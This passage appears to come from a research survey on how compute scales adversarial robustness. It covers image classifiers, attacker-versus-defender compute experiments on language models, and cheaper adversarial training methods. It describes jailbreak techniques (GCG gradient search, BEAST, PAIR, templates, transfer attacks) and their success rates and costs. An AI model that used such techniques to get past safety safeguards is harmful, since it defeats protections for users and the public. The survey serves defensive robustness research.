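At that rate, compute alone would have had to grow more than a trillionfold to raise the record from 44% to 71%. Better methods and more data must therefore account for most of the progress. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that extra FLOP help much less in adversarial training than in ordinary training. They took the faster rate for ordinary training from earlier research instead of training a matching set of ordinary models, so the comparison is rough.

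The exponent may also be too pessimistic. Their best model reached only 60.14%, and when they followed a published recipe that had produced 63.58%, they got 59.92% and could not explain the gap. Runs with synthetic images gained more from compute than runs without them, but they used only a million such images, while the 71% record used 50 million. If robustness requires as much data as Schmidt and colleagues' theorem suggests, the larger models may have had too little.

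### A scaling law with enough data

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used image generators to make hundreds of millions of new pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. For their scaling law, they trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images, and showed each image about once. Their fitted law is

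$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

where *L* is the test loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the data grows. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data.

*A* is 6.69. *B* and *E* depend on how realistic the synthetic images are, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured with FID, a score that is zero when generated images match the statistics of real ones. At an FID of zero, *B* would be 9.89 and *E* would be 0.48. For their best generator, which has an FID of 1.65, the fit gives a *B* of 7.53 and an *E* of 0.56. The law also predicted the losses of models trained on two datasets that they had left out of the fit.

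Training takes about 7,822*ND* FLOP, compared with 6*ND* for a language model. It takes more because the ten-step search for adversarial images multiplies the compute per update by nine, and because the convolutional networks used here apply the same parameters at many positions in an image. If only the extra compute is counted as going to robustness, its share of the run is eight-ninths, or 89%.

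For a given compute budget *C*, the loss is lowest when model size *N* grows as *C*^0.48 and the number of training images *D* grows as *C*^0.52. A developer with four times the compute should therefore roughly double both. This is close to the rule for language models, though a simpler fit gave somewhat more weight to model size. According to all the fits, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its budget and was trained on too few images.

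Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million parameters with the same training compute as the larger model. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about a point more than the larger model, and was three times as efficient in size and in the compute needed to run it. The saving in training compute was smaller, about 20% fewer FLOP for equal robustness. Their largest model, with 366 million parameters, was trained on 500 million images, some repeated, and set a record of 73.71% robust accuracy with 93.68% clean accuracy.

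### What ten times the compute buys

The record run used about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifteenth of the compute for pretraining the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, to sort thumbnails into ten classes. Putting its size and data into the law gives

$$L = \frac{6.69}{(3.66 \times 10^8)^{0.24}} + \frac{7.53}{(5 \times 10^8)^{0.23}} + 0.56 \approx 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695$$

Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss *L* to robust accuracy with a fitted line, 1.2575 − 0.7496*L*, which gives 73.6%, close to the measured 73.71%. The close agreement is partly luck, because the line predicts accuracy under a slightly weaker attack than AutoAttack and the actual run mixed in some real photographs.

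Multiplying both *N* and *D* by the square root of 10, about 3.16, uses ten times the compute. The first two terms fall to 0.045 and 0.058, and *E* does not change.

| Training compute | Parameters | Images | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 366 million | 500 million | 73.6% |
| 10 times as much | 1.2 billion | 1.6 billion | 76.0% |
| 100 times as much | 3.7 billion | 5 billion | 77.8% |
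| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 83.7% |

A tenfold increase in compute would reduce the model's error rate on attacked images from 26.4% to 24.0%, removing about one failure in eleven. A second tenfold increase would reduce it by another 1.8 percentage points. The larger models lie well outside the range of the fit, so the actual gains could differ.

Better data would help more than that. The limit is 83.7% with existing image generators and would be about 90% with perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even then, reaching human performance would take around 10^30 FLOP, at least 10,000 times as much as today's large commercial training runs.

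Developers can also use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed at run time. By the same law, a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss, which is worthwhile for a model that will answer millions of queries.

### Images that no longer have a right answer

The 90% ceiling might be a weakness of the training method or a fault in the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images that their best model got wrong. The three people also classified the original versions, and their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked ones.

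The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 attacked images were invalid. Some were too distorted to recognise. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the model. A horse, for example, had come to look like a dog, so a classifier that called it a dog could reasonably be considered correct.

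If people labeled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test would be 90.46%, very near the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The match is suggestive, but both numbers are uncertain. Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attack targeted the model, not them. Another formula fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues puts *E* at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would lower the ceiling to about 87%. The study better supports the more modest conclusion that changing every pixel by 8 can sometimes change what a small picture shows. Extra compute cannot fix those cases, but the remaining 1,902 failures were mistakes that people could often avoid.

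### The price in clean accuracy

Robust models have usually been worse at labelling ordinary (clean) images. Many developers control this trade-off with a training loss called TRADES, which adds a penalty for any change in the model's answer under attack to the error on the clean image. Raising the weight on the penalty should increase robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy.

Giving up a little robust accuracy can raise clean accuracy by much more. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same network with different settings of the weight. Lowering it from 3 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.21% and reduced robust accuracy by 0.09 points. Raising it from 3 to 6 reduced both.

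| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Clean and robust accuracy have both risen since the first of these robust models, so developers now give up less clean accuracy for robustness but use more compute and data. Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary classifiers, which get nearly 100% on CIFAR-10, and they lose more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top model on RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and only 42.66% robust accuracy.

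### Results from 2025 and 2026

Bartoldson and colleagues' model was still first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* appeared in June 2026. A modified version had seemed to do better, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

Wu and colleagues reached a higher figure, 74.97%, but it is not on the leaderboard. They replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which lets every part of an image influence every other part. A smaller version with a shorter training run had reached 71.31%. Based on their reported training speeds, the best model took about 16 times as much chip time, so accuracy rose by about 3 points for each tenfold increase in chip time. That is close to the scaling law's prediction, even though the type of network is different.

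The scale of the task has changed more. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a version of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, from the start of pretraining on web data. Earlier defences had saved compute by adapting a finished CLIP model with a short round of adversarial training. Wang and colleagues limited the compute for their longer training by starting with small images and two-step attacks, then moving to larger images and up to four steps.

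With no special training for ImageNet's categories, Wang and colleagues' model had 60.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under pixel changes of up to 4. The best of the adapted models had 42.5%, and OpenAI's original CLIP had 0%. The model's clean accuracy was 74.8%, against 76.6% for the original. The loss was larger on a set of deliberately difficult photographs, where clean accuracy was 46.1% against 77.5%. Wang and colleagues also used a larger network and different data from the earlier models, which may explain some of the improvement.

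Scale without adversarial training helps against weaker threats. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested many vision models on random noise, masks, image corruptions and unusual renderings of objects. The average attack success rate fell by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. None of these tests searched for a particular model's weak points. Ordinary pretraining does little against attacks that do, as the original CLIP's score of 0% shows.

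### What carries over to language models

Some broad findings may well carry over to chatbots, namely that returns diminish, that data matters as much as model size, and that balancing the two well saves compute. The specific numbers don't carry over. An attacker can send a chatbot any text at all, so there is no counterpart to the limit of 8 per pixel and no reason to expect a ceiling at 90%. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem is about small changes to continuous inputs, so it doesn't directly apply to text, which is discrete.

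Image researchers usually use adversarial training for the whole run, so about 89% of its compute goes to the defence. In contrast, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that language-model spam filters needed between 0.03% and 0.3% of pretraining compute to meet a fixed target, and that larger models needed a smaller share.

The scaling laws for image classifiers also hold the attacker's compute fixed. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted theirs to a 40-step attack, which takes about 10^13 FLOP per image against their largest model, or six billionths of the compute used to train it. Their formula has no term for how much compute the attacker uses.

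One part of the image research applies directly to chatbots, because many of them accept pictures and an attacker can hide a manipulation in the pixels. Wang and colleagues connected their robust CLIP to a language model to make a chatbot called LLaVA, then trained the chatbot on attacked images too. This second stage made it even more robust. The same stage failed completely when they tried it on a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP.

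## Experiments pitting attacker compute against defender compute in language models

Real attackers can search for longer than the image scaling laws assume. Howe and colleagues varied the attacker's compute, the defender's compute and the size of the language model to estimate how much more compute an attacker needs when a developer uses more for defence. At every model size they tested, attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, though, so the defender might eventually have the advantage with very large models.

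In these experiments, defender compute is the compute used for adversarial training after pretraining, including the search for attacked examples. Attacker compute is the compute used to attack one input, such as an email. Neither figure measures the share of its compute that a company uses for safety.

### The models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They turned the models into classifiers by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuning each model on 20,000 examples.

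In six classification tasks, the models had to recognise spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, pick the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, pick the more harmless of two, check whether two passwords matched, and say which of two words was longer. In a seventh task, StrongREJECT, chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful requests.

Classifiers allow a fair comparison across a thousandfold range of sizes because even the smallest model classified at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly. On StrongREJECT, by contrast, only the models with 3 billion parameters or more refused over 90% of the requests before any attack. A classifier's answer is also either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge how harmful it is.

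Each attack was automated and added a short string of text to the input without changing the rest. The weakest tried random strings. The strongest, a gradient search called GCG, used the model's parameters to find the changes most likely to cause a mistake. A third, BEAST, used another language model to build its strings and needed access only to the target's outputs.

### Larger models are not reliably safer

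Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the gradient search almost always succeeded against the smallest Pythia model but succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On word lengths, size made no visible difference. Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed, except on StrongREJECT, where larger models were steadily more robust. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had already been through safety training.

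*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), an early account of the project by FAR.AI, the nonprofit that ran it, also reported large differences in robustness between models of the same size. Changing the random seed, or starting from a slightly earlier version of the pretrained model, could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than making it ten times as large. FAR.AI's explanation is that training can arrive at many solutions that work equally well on ordinary inputs, and only some of them resist attack.

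Scaling up pretraining is therefore an inefficient and uncertain way to improve robustness. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024), one of the project's researchers, said that attack success on spam fell from around 90% to 10%, but only with a thousandfold increase in model size.

### What attackers gain from more compute

More attacker compute had a far more regular effect. Attack success rose smoothly with it across models, sizes and types of attack, roughly following

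$$\frac{p}{1-p} = k\,A^{a}$$

where *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *A* is the attacker's compute, and *k* and *a* are constants fitted to each model and attack. The left-hand side is the odds of success. If *a* were 1, ten times the compute would multiply the odds by ten. An attack that worked 2% of the time would then work 17% of the time with ten times the compute, 67% with a hundred times and 95% with a thousand times.

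Larger models usually had a smaller *a*, meaning that attackers gained less from extra compute against them. But on word lengths, model size made almost no difference to *a*, and on spam, BEAST gained more from extra compute against larger Pythia models than against smaller ones.

The curve of attack success against attacker compute flattens as success approaches 100%, and attackers may reach the flat part quickly. On commercial models, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that most of the gain came in the first few steps of an attack, with diminishing returns from further compute.

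When models write free text, part of the measured rise can also come from grading errors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that an automated judge can make a mistake on every attempt. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes, and its errors are independent, a model that always refuses will appear to fail at least once in 90 attempts about 60% of the time. Howe and colleagues' classifiers avoid this problem because the correct label is known.

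### What defenders gain from adversarial training

Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in much of image research, where robust models were less accurate on unaltered images.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more FLOP, because each round took more compute. As models grow, robustness training can therefore use examples more efficiently but compute less efficiently. A developer who pays people to write attacks might care more about the number of examples than about compute.

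In the spam result mentioned earlier, adversarial training with 0.001% of pretraining compute cut attack success from 50% to under 10% against an attacker with a millionth of pretraining compute. In the chart of attacks on the undefended spam filters, the largest model's position on the compute axis is partly inferred. A bug had undercounted the FLOP of some attacks on this 11.6-billion-parameter model when they ran on several GPUs, so Howe and colleagues raised its figures to match the other models' as a share of pretraining compute. This is reasonable because Pythia's developers pretrained every model on the same number of tokens, so an attack of a given length should take the same share at every size.

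Producing training examples by gradient search also takes a lot of compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that searches inside the model instead and cuts its FLOP per training step by a further 29.6%, with some loss of robustness.

### The exchange rate between defence and attack

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues chose a fixed success rate of 2% and calculated how much compute an attacker needed to reach it after each amount of adversarial training. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the results for each model lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to

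$$A = c\,D^{b}$$

*D* is the defender's compute, *A* is the attacker's compute for one input, *b* is the slope of the line, and *c* is a constant. If *b* is 1, an attacker must double its compute each time the defender does to keep the same success rate. If *b* is below 1, the attacker can keep that rate while increasing compute more slowly than the defender.

The slopes were below 1 for every model size. If the slope *b* were 0.5 (an illustrative value, not a measured one), a developer who used 100 times as much compute for adversarial training would force the attacker to use only 100^0.5, or 10, times as much.

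| Increase in defender compute | Increase in attacker compute if *b* = 0.5 | If *b* = 0.8 | If *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 40 times | 100 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 1,600 times | 10,000 times |

The exact value of *b* matters a great deal to a developer with a large budget. In his 2024 talk, Gleave described the relation as proportional, so that doubling the compute spent on defence would double the compute needed for an attack. The slopes in the 2025 paper are less favourable to defenders.

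Defence still helps when the slope is low, because the attacker has to use more compute, and 10 times as much will be too much for some attackers. But a developer who relies on adversarial training alone will need to increase its compute rapidly to stay ahead of attackers whose compute is growing too.

Howe and colleagues tested only one kind of defence, and a better method could raise both *b* and *c*. Developers can also add safeguard classifiers or use more compute at run time. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra run-time compute helps most when a model is already robust.

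### One defence against many attacks

The slope relates the total compute used for defence, which a developer spends once, to the compute needed to attack a single input, which an attacker may have to spend again for every target. In the spam example, the defence took 10 times as much compute as one attack, so an attacker who targets more than 10 emails uses more than the developer did. If *b* is 0.5 and the developer increases defence compute 100-fold, the defence takes as much compute as 1,000 of the original attacks, and each new attack takes as much as 10 of them. The attacker now has to target 100 emails to match the developer's compute. This higher break-even point is worse for the developer, but a spammer who sends millions of emails will still use far more compute than the developer.

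Compute per successful attack is more informative than compute per attempt. Before adversarial training, half of the attacks at this budget worked, so a success took about two attempts, or two millionths of pretraining compute. Afterwards, fewer than one in ten worked, so a success took more than ten millionths. If every attempt uses its full budget, that is at least a fivefold increase, and a single success takes about as much compute as the whole defence.

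This favours the defender when attackers need many successes, as spammers do, but someone who wants a chatbot's help with a serious crime may need only one. Attackers can also share a string that works or reuse it on other inputs, in which case they too need to run the search only once.

### Whether larger models favour the defender

As models grew, the compute needed for attacks to succeed 2% of the time rose relative to the compute spent on defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, a large enough model with adversarial training could take more compute to attack than to defend. A slope below 1 for each model is compatible with this, because the slope describes the effect of adding defence to the same model, while moving to a larger model shifts the whole line.

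*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, which reanalysed the same data, gives some idea of how large the shift might be. It measured the defender compute needed to bring attack success on spam down to 10% and keep it there at the next test. With *N* parameters, the requirement grew as

$$D \propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much defender compute. The test attack always ran for the same number of steps, and each step took about ten times as much compute on a model ten times as large. At a fixed success rate, the attacker's bill grew tenfold while the defender's grew fourfold. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, though the estimate for word lengths was too uncertain to settle the direction.

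This is encouraging for defenders, but the training method varied with model size. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, and they strengthened the training attacks more slowly for the small models. That probably made small models appear to need more compute to defend than they did, which would exaggerate the advantage of size. The four smallest models did share one method, but their results give an exponent anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. The largest model in the reanalysis had 2.6 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards.

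Attackers might also try harder when models are larger. Gleave argued in 2024 that bigger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets, so the balance between attackers and defenders might not change much. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, in 2026 he was relatively optimistic that careful developers could contain the worst misuse, although his group could still break some products' safeguards for a few hundred dollars.

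Attackers can also use better models. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) studied attacks in which one language model tries to persuade another to misbehave, and found that the gap between the two models' scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning predicted the success rate. By this measure, a defender should gain from scale against an attacker who keeps using the same model, but not against one who can upgrade at the same pace.

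### What the fractions would mean for a large training run

Howe and colleagues report compute as a fraction of pretraining, which makes it easy to calculate what the same fractions would cost for a much larger model. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to exceed 10^26 FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. At the same prices as before, which are $2 per GPU-hour and 25% of a peak speed that Epoch AI puts at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs

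$$\frac{10^{26}}{9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.25 \times 3600} \times \$2 \approx \$225 \text{ million}$$

| | Share of pretraining compute | Largest Pythia model | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100% | 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, $50,000 | 10^26 FLOP, $225 million |
| Adversarial training, once | 0.001% | 2.2 × 10^17 FLOP, $0.50 | 10^21 FLOP, $2,250 |
| Attack on one email | 0.0001% | 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP, $0.05 | 10^20 FLOP, $225 |

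These figures are conversions, not forecasts, because no experiment shows that the percentages hold up to the scale of the larger run, which uses about 4,500 times as much compute as the largest Pythia model did. The percentages also depend heavily on the choice of test. In the reanalysis, spam filters needed at least 0.03% of pretraining compute to get below 10%, partly because it tested them with a search at least as long and required them to stay below 10% at the next test. At 0.03%, the defence in the last column would cost about $67,000 instead of $2,250.

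The fractions also depend on how much text a model was trained on. An attack runs the model many times, so its cost depends on the number of parameters and not on the length of pretraining. If a developer trained the largest Pythia model on 30 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion, pretraining would cost 100 times as much, but the same attack would still cost 5 cents and the same adversarial training 50 cents. Both fractions would therefore be 100 times smaller. If the 10^26 FLOP run used 30 trillion tokens, the table would overstate both costs by a factor of 100, and the attack would cost about $2.

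The ratio between the two amounts of compute is more reliable, since both depend on the number of parameters in the same way. However, the task is still spam detection, which has only two possible answers. A chatbot has to handle a wide range of harmful requests in many languages, so protecting it will presumably take many more examples than protecting a spam filter.

### Attacks the model did not train on

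Developers can't know in advance which attacks people will use. Howe and colleagues therefore trained models against one attack and tested them with others.

Training against the gradient search protected models of every size well against BEAST, a weaker attack. It also helped against a gradient search twice as long as the longest one used in training. Training only on random strings lowered the gradient search's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. FAR.AI's 2024 account reported instead that only the larger models benefited, but its tests used a much shorter search. In the reanalysis, training on random strings never brought the gradient search's success rate down to 10%. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, so more compute did not make up for training on a weak attack.

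The position of the added text also affected robustness. All the training attacks put it at the end of the input. When the test attack put it slightly earlier, large models kept most of their robustness, while some smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the test attack put it at the start, no model was reliably protected. Howe and colleagues ran this last test only once per model because it took a lot of compute, but the results were similar at every model size.

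Larger models therefore coped better with a small change in the attack but not with a large one. The exchange rate between attacker and defender compute was also worse for the defender under unfamiliar attacks, with even lower slopes than for the attack used in training.

Defences that developers test only against weak attackers often fail against stronger ones. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), for example, adversarial training of a document retrieval model seemed to reduce attack success much more in a test with a small search budget than in one with a larger budget.

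### How much compute it takes to jailbreak a chat model

Most of these results come from classifiers, but Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the compute needed to jailbreak models that generate text. They borrowed the idea of a work factor, the effort needed to break a system, from computer security. An attack success rate measured over ten attempts doesn't capture this effort, because it is the same for a model that complies on the first attempt and one that complies only on the tenth.

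Each model received 200 harmful requests, with up to ten attack steps per request. The compute for each step included the FLOP used by the target model, by any model that helped write the attack, and by the judge that checked the answer. The reported measure was the average compute spent per request by the time half of the requests had succeeded. A higher number means the model takes more compute to break.

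They used three kinds of attack: templates that wrap a request in standard wording or formatting, rewriting, in which another language model revises a failed request, and the gradient search that Howe and colleagues used.

| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before post-training | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after fine-tuning on examples | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
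| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Qwen3 4B with safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

The figures are in trillions of FLOP, and "not reached" means that fewer than half of the requests succeeded within ten steps.

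All of these amounts are small compared with pretraining. Howe and colleagues estimate that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens, so pretraining took roughly 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Even the gradient search needed less than a billionth of that per request. The gradient attacks took one to three minutes of GPU time per request, which costs up to about 10 cents at $2 an hour. That is far more GPU time than the FLOP alone would suggest, and Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that FLOP leave out practical limits such as memory speed.

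#### More post-training can undo earlier gains

Tulu 3 is an open family of models with a released version from each stage of training, and each later stage made the model easier to break. Attack templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage, which fine-tuned the model on example answers. They succeeded on 67% after the second, which trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and on 90% after the third, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

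Total post-training compute is therefore a poor guide to robustness. A developer can use more of it and end up with a less robust model, perhaps because the later training rewards other things. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that rewarding correct answers led the model to give less weight to careful refusals. They did not test either explanation by changing the training. If either is right, developers may need to repeat some safety fine-tuning after capabilities training, and that compute would count toward the robustness share.

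#### Size helps most against expensive attacks

Increasing Qwen2.5 from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters multiplied the compute needed for the gradient search by 20, but for templates by only 2.8. An attack on a larger model uses more FLOP even when it needs no more attempts, since generating each answer takes more calculation. Success rates fell less sharply. After ten steps, the gradient search succeeded on 99% of requests against the small model and 73% against the large one, while templates went only from 99% to 94%. An attacker facing the larger model could choose the method that needs less compute.

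Attackers can also run the compute-heavy search on a small open model and try the resulting attacks on a larger one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter target, 15% of the requests succeeded. Success rose quickly and then levelled off as compute on the small model increased. The smooth rise in success that Howe and colleagues found applies when an attacker can search on the target itself.

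#### Safety training can protect against one attack and not another

Qwen3 4B has a version with extra reinforcement learning for safety. That training increased the compute needed for template attacks by 16% and for rewriting attacks by 43%. It also reduced the success rate of rewriting after ten steps from 98% to 75%. But it raised the success rate of the gradient search from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this rise to the training data, which consisted of attacks in natural language, whereas the gradient search produces strange strings that people would rarely write.

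This fits the limits on transfer that Howe and colleagues found, although the comparison involves only one pair of models. It also means a developer can spend compute on safety, measure a real improvement against the attacks in its training data, and still make the model easier to break in another way.

The benefit also varied by subject, which an average over all 200 requests would hide. When attackers used templates, the compute needed to break the safety-trained version varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment requiring far more than cybercrime. Attackers got more per unit of compute from the safety-trained version than from the original when they asked for help with cybercrime or other illegal activities.

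These comparisons have weaknesses. The largest models had 8 billion parameters, none of the attacks adapted to a particular defence, and another language model judged the answers. If that judge wrongly counted 2% of refusals as successful attacks, a model that always refused would appear to fail on up to 18% of requests within ten attempts. Such errors could distort small differences between models but are unlikely to explain the jump from 50% to 90% in Tulu 3.

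## Experiments on cheaper ways to train robustness in

Since 2024, researchers have reduced the compute needed for adversarial training by attacking the numbers inside a language model instead of its input text. Others have changed the pretraining data. The choice of method often mattered more than the amount of compute, and some of the methods that used less compute protected models best. But every method failed against some attacks, and several made models refuse harmless requests.

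### Attacking numbers instead of words

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before it does anything else with it. A program can change an embedding by a tiny amount, much as an attacker changes a pixel. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this to bring the image researchers' method to chatbots. For each harmful request *x*, their program looks for a small change δ to the embeddings that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible. It then adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower

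$$-\log P_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log P_\theta(\text{harmful answer} \mid x+\delta)$$

This sum falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Training on it alone could teach a model to refuse everything, so one version of the method also trains on ordinary conversations, and another keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

The search takes ten steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, so an attacked example needs 20 passes through the model. R2D2, an earlier method that runs the gradient search on text, needs 2,570 passes per example. Over a whole training run, the version without ordinary conversations used about 553,000 passes and R2D2 used 166 million, 299 times as many.

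Training on embeddings took less compute than R2D2 and also protected one model better. PAIR, an attack that rewrites requests, succeeded on 40% of requests against a version of Zephyr 7B trained with R2D2 and on 10% against one trained on embeddings. On two other models, PAIR still succeeded often after embedding training with ordinary conversations. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the training on one model without any attacks, it became no more robust, which suggests that extra practice at refusing is not enough without the attacks.

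It is surprising that training on changed embeddings works, because a changed embedding usually matches no real word. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies why it works, using a simplified model of attention. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training against added text of one length protects against quadratically longer additions. If that holds widely, developers can save compute by training on short attacks.

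Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack deeper into the model by changing the activations at several layers as well as the embeddings. Activations are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. They compared this method with plain refusal training, which uses the same kinds of examples without an attack.

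| Llama 3 8B | Relative training compute | Gradient search succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 19.7% | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 1 | 3.9% | 14.3% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with internal attacks | 9 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 61.3% |

Plain refusal training gave most of the protection against the gradient search with a ninth of the compute. It did not help against PAIR, but training with the internal attacks did. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their automated grader sometimes counted refusals as successful attacks, so the true success rates may be lower. They also found prompts by hand that still broke the most robust version.

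### How much money the cheaper methods save

Counting passes overstates the saving. On Llama 2 7B, Sheshadri and colleagues needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. *MixAT* (2025) finds an even smaller gap on Zephyr 7B, where R2D2 took 128 GPU-hours ($192) and training on embeddings took 13 ($20). One likely reason the saving in GPU-hours is smaller is that a chip can test many candidate texts at once, whereas the steps of a search through embeddings must run one after another.

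Even R2D2 is cheap compared with pretraining. At the prices used earlier, pretraining Qwen2.5 7B would cost about $1 million, so $192 is about 0.02% of the pretraining cost for a model of that size, and $20 is 0.002%. Costs in *MixAT* rise roughly in proportion to model size. If that continued, one of its runs on a trillion-parameter model would cost around $2,000, though a commercial developer would want far more than a few hundred training steps.

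He et al. calculate that the search for adversarial perturbations takes about two-thirds of the compute in latent adversarial training. They run the search on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons removed from one type of block, which cuts the FLOP per step by about 20%. On a small model, that saves a dollar or two per run. A developer with a large model might save more, but would also want to know how many new attacks the training stops.

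### Covering more kinds of attack

Separate success rates for each attack can understate how vulnerable a model is, because different attacks work on different requests. *MixAT* therefore counts a harmful request as successful if the model complies when asked directly or through any of six jailbreak methods. By this measure, after training on embeddings alone, 67.5% of harmful requests still succeeded on Zephyr 7B and 82.5% on Llama 3 8B.

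*MixAT* introduces a method that uses persuasive paraphrases of harmful requests, which a language model can write for under a dollar per run. In half of the training batches, the program searches for damaging embeddings around a paraphrase instead of around the original request. This exposes the model to a wider range of attacks with hardly any extra searching.

| Training | Cost | Harmful requests broken | Harmless requests answered | Conversation score (MT-Bench) |
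|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, no defence | none | 100% | 98.8% | 61.4 |
| R2D2 | $192 | 77.5% | 33.6% | 50.2 |
| Embeddings only | $20 | 67.5% | 50.0% | 53.7 |
| Paraphrases and embeddings | $11 | 15.0% | 74.0% | 54.3 |
| The same with some gradient search | $80 | 7.5% | 56.4% | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | none | 90.0% | 98.0% | 73.3 |
| Paraphrases and embeddings | $22 | 25.0% | 40.0% | 55.6 |
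| Qwen2.5 14B, no defence | none | 100% | 99.2% | 85.3 |
| Paraphrases and embeddings | $30 | 15.0% | 40.4% | 62.3 |

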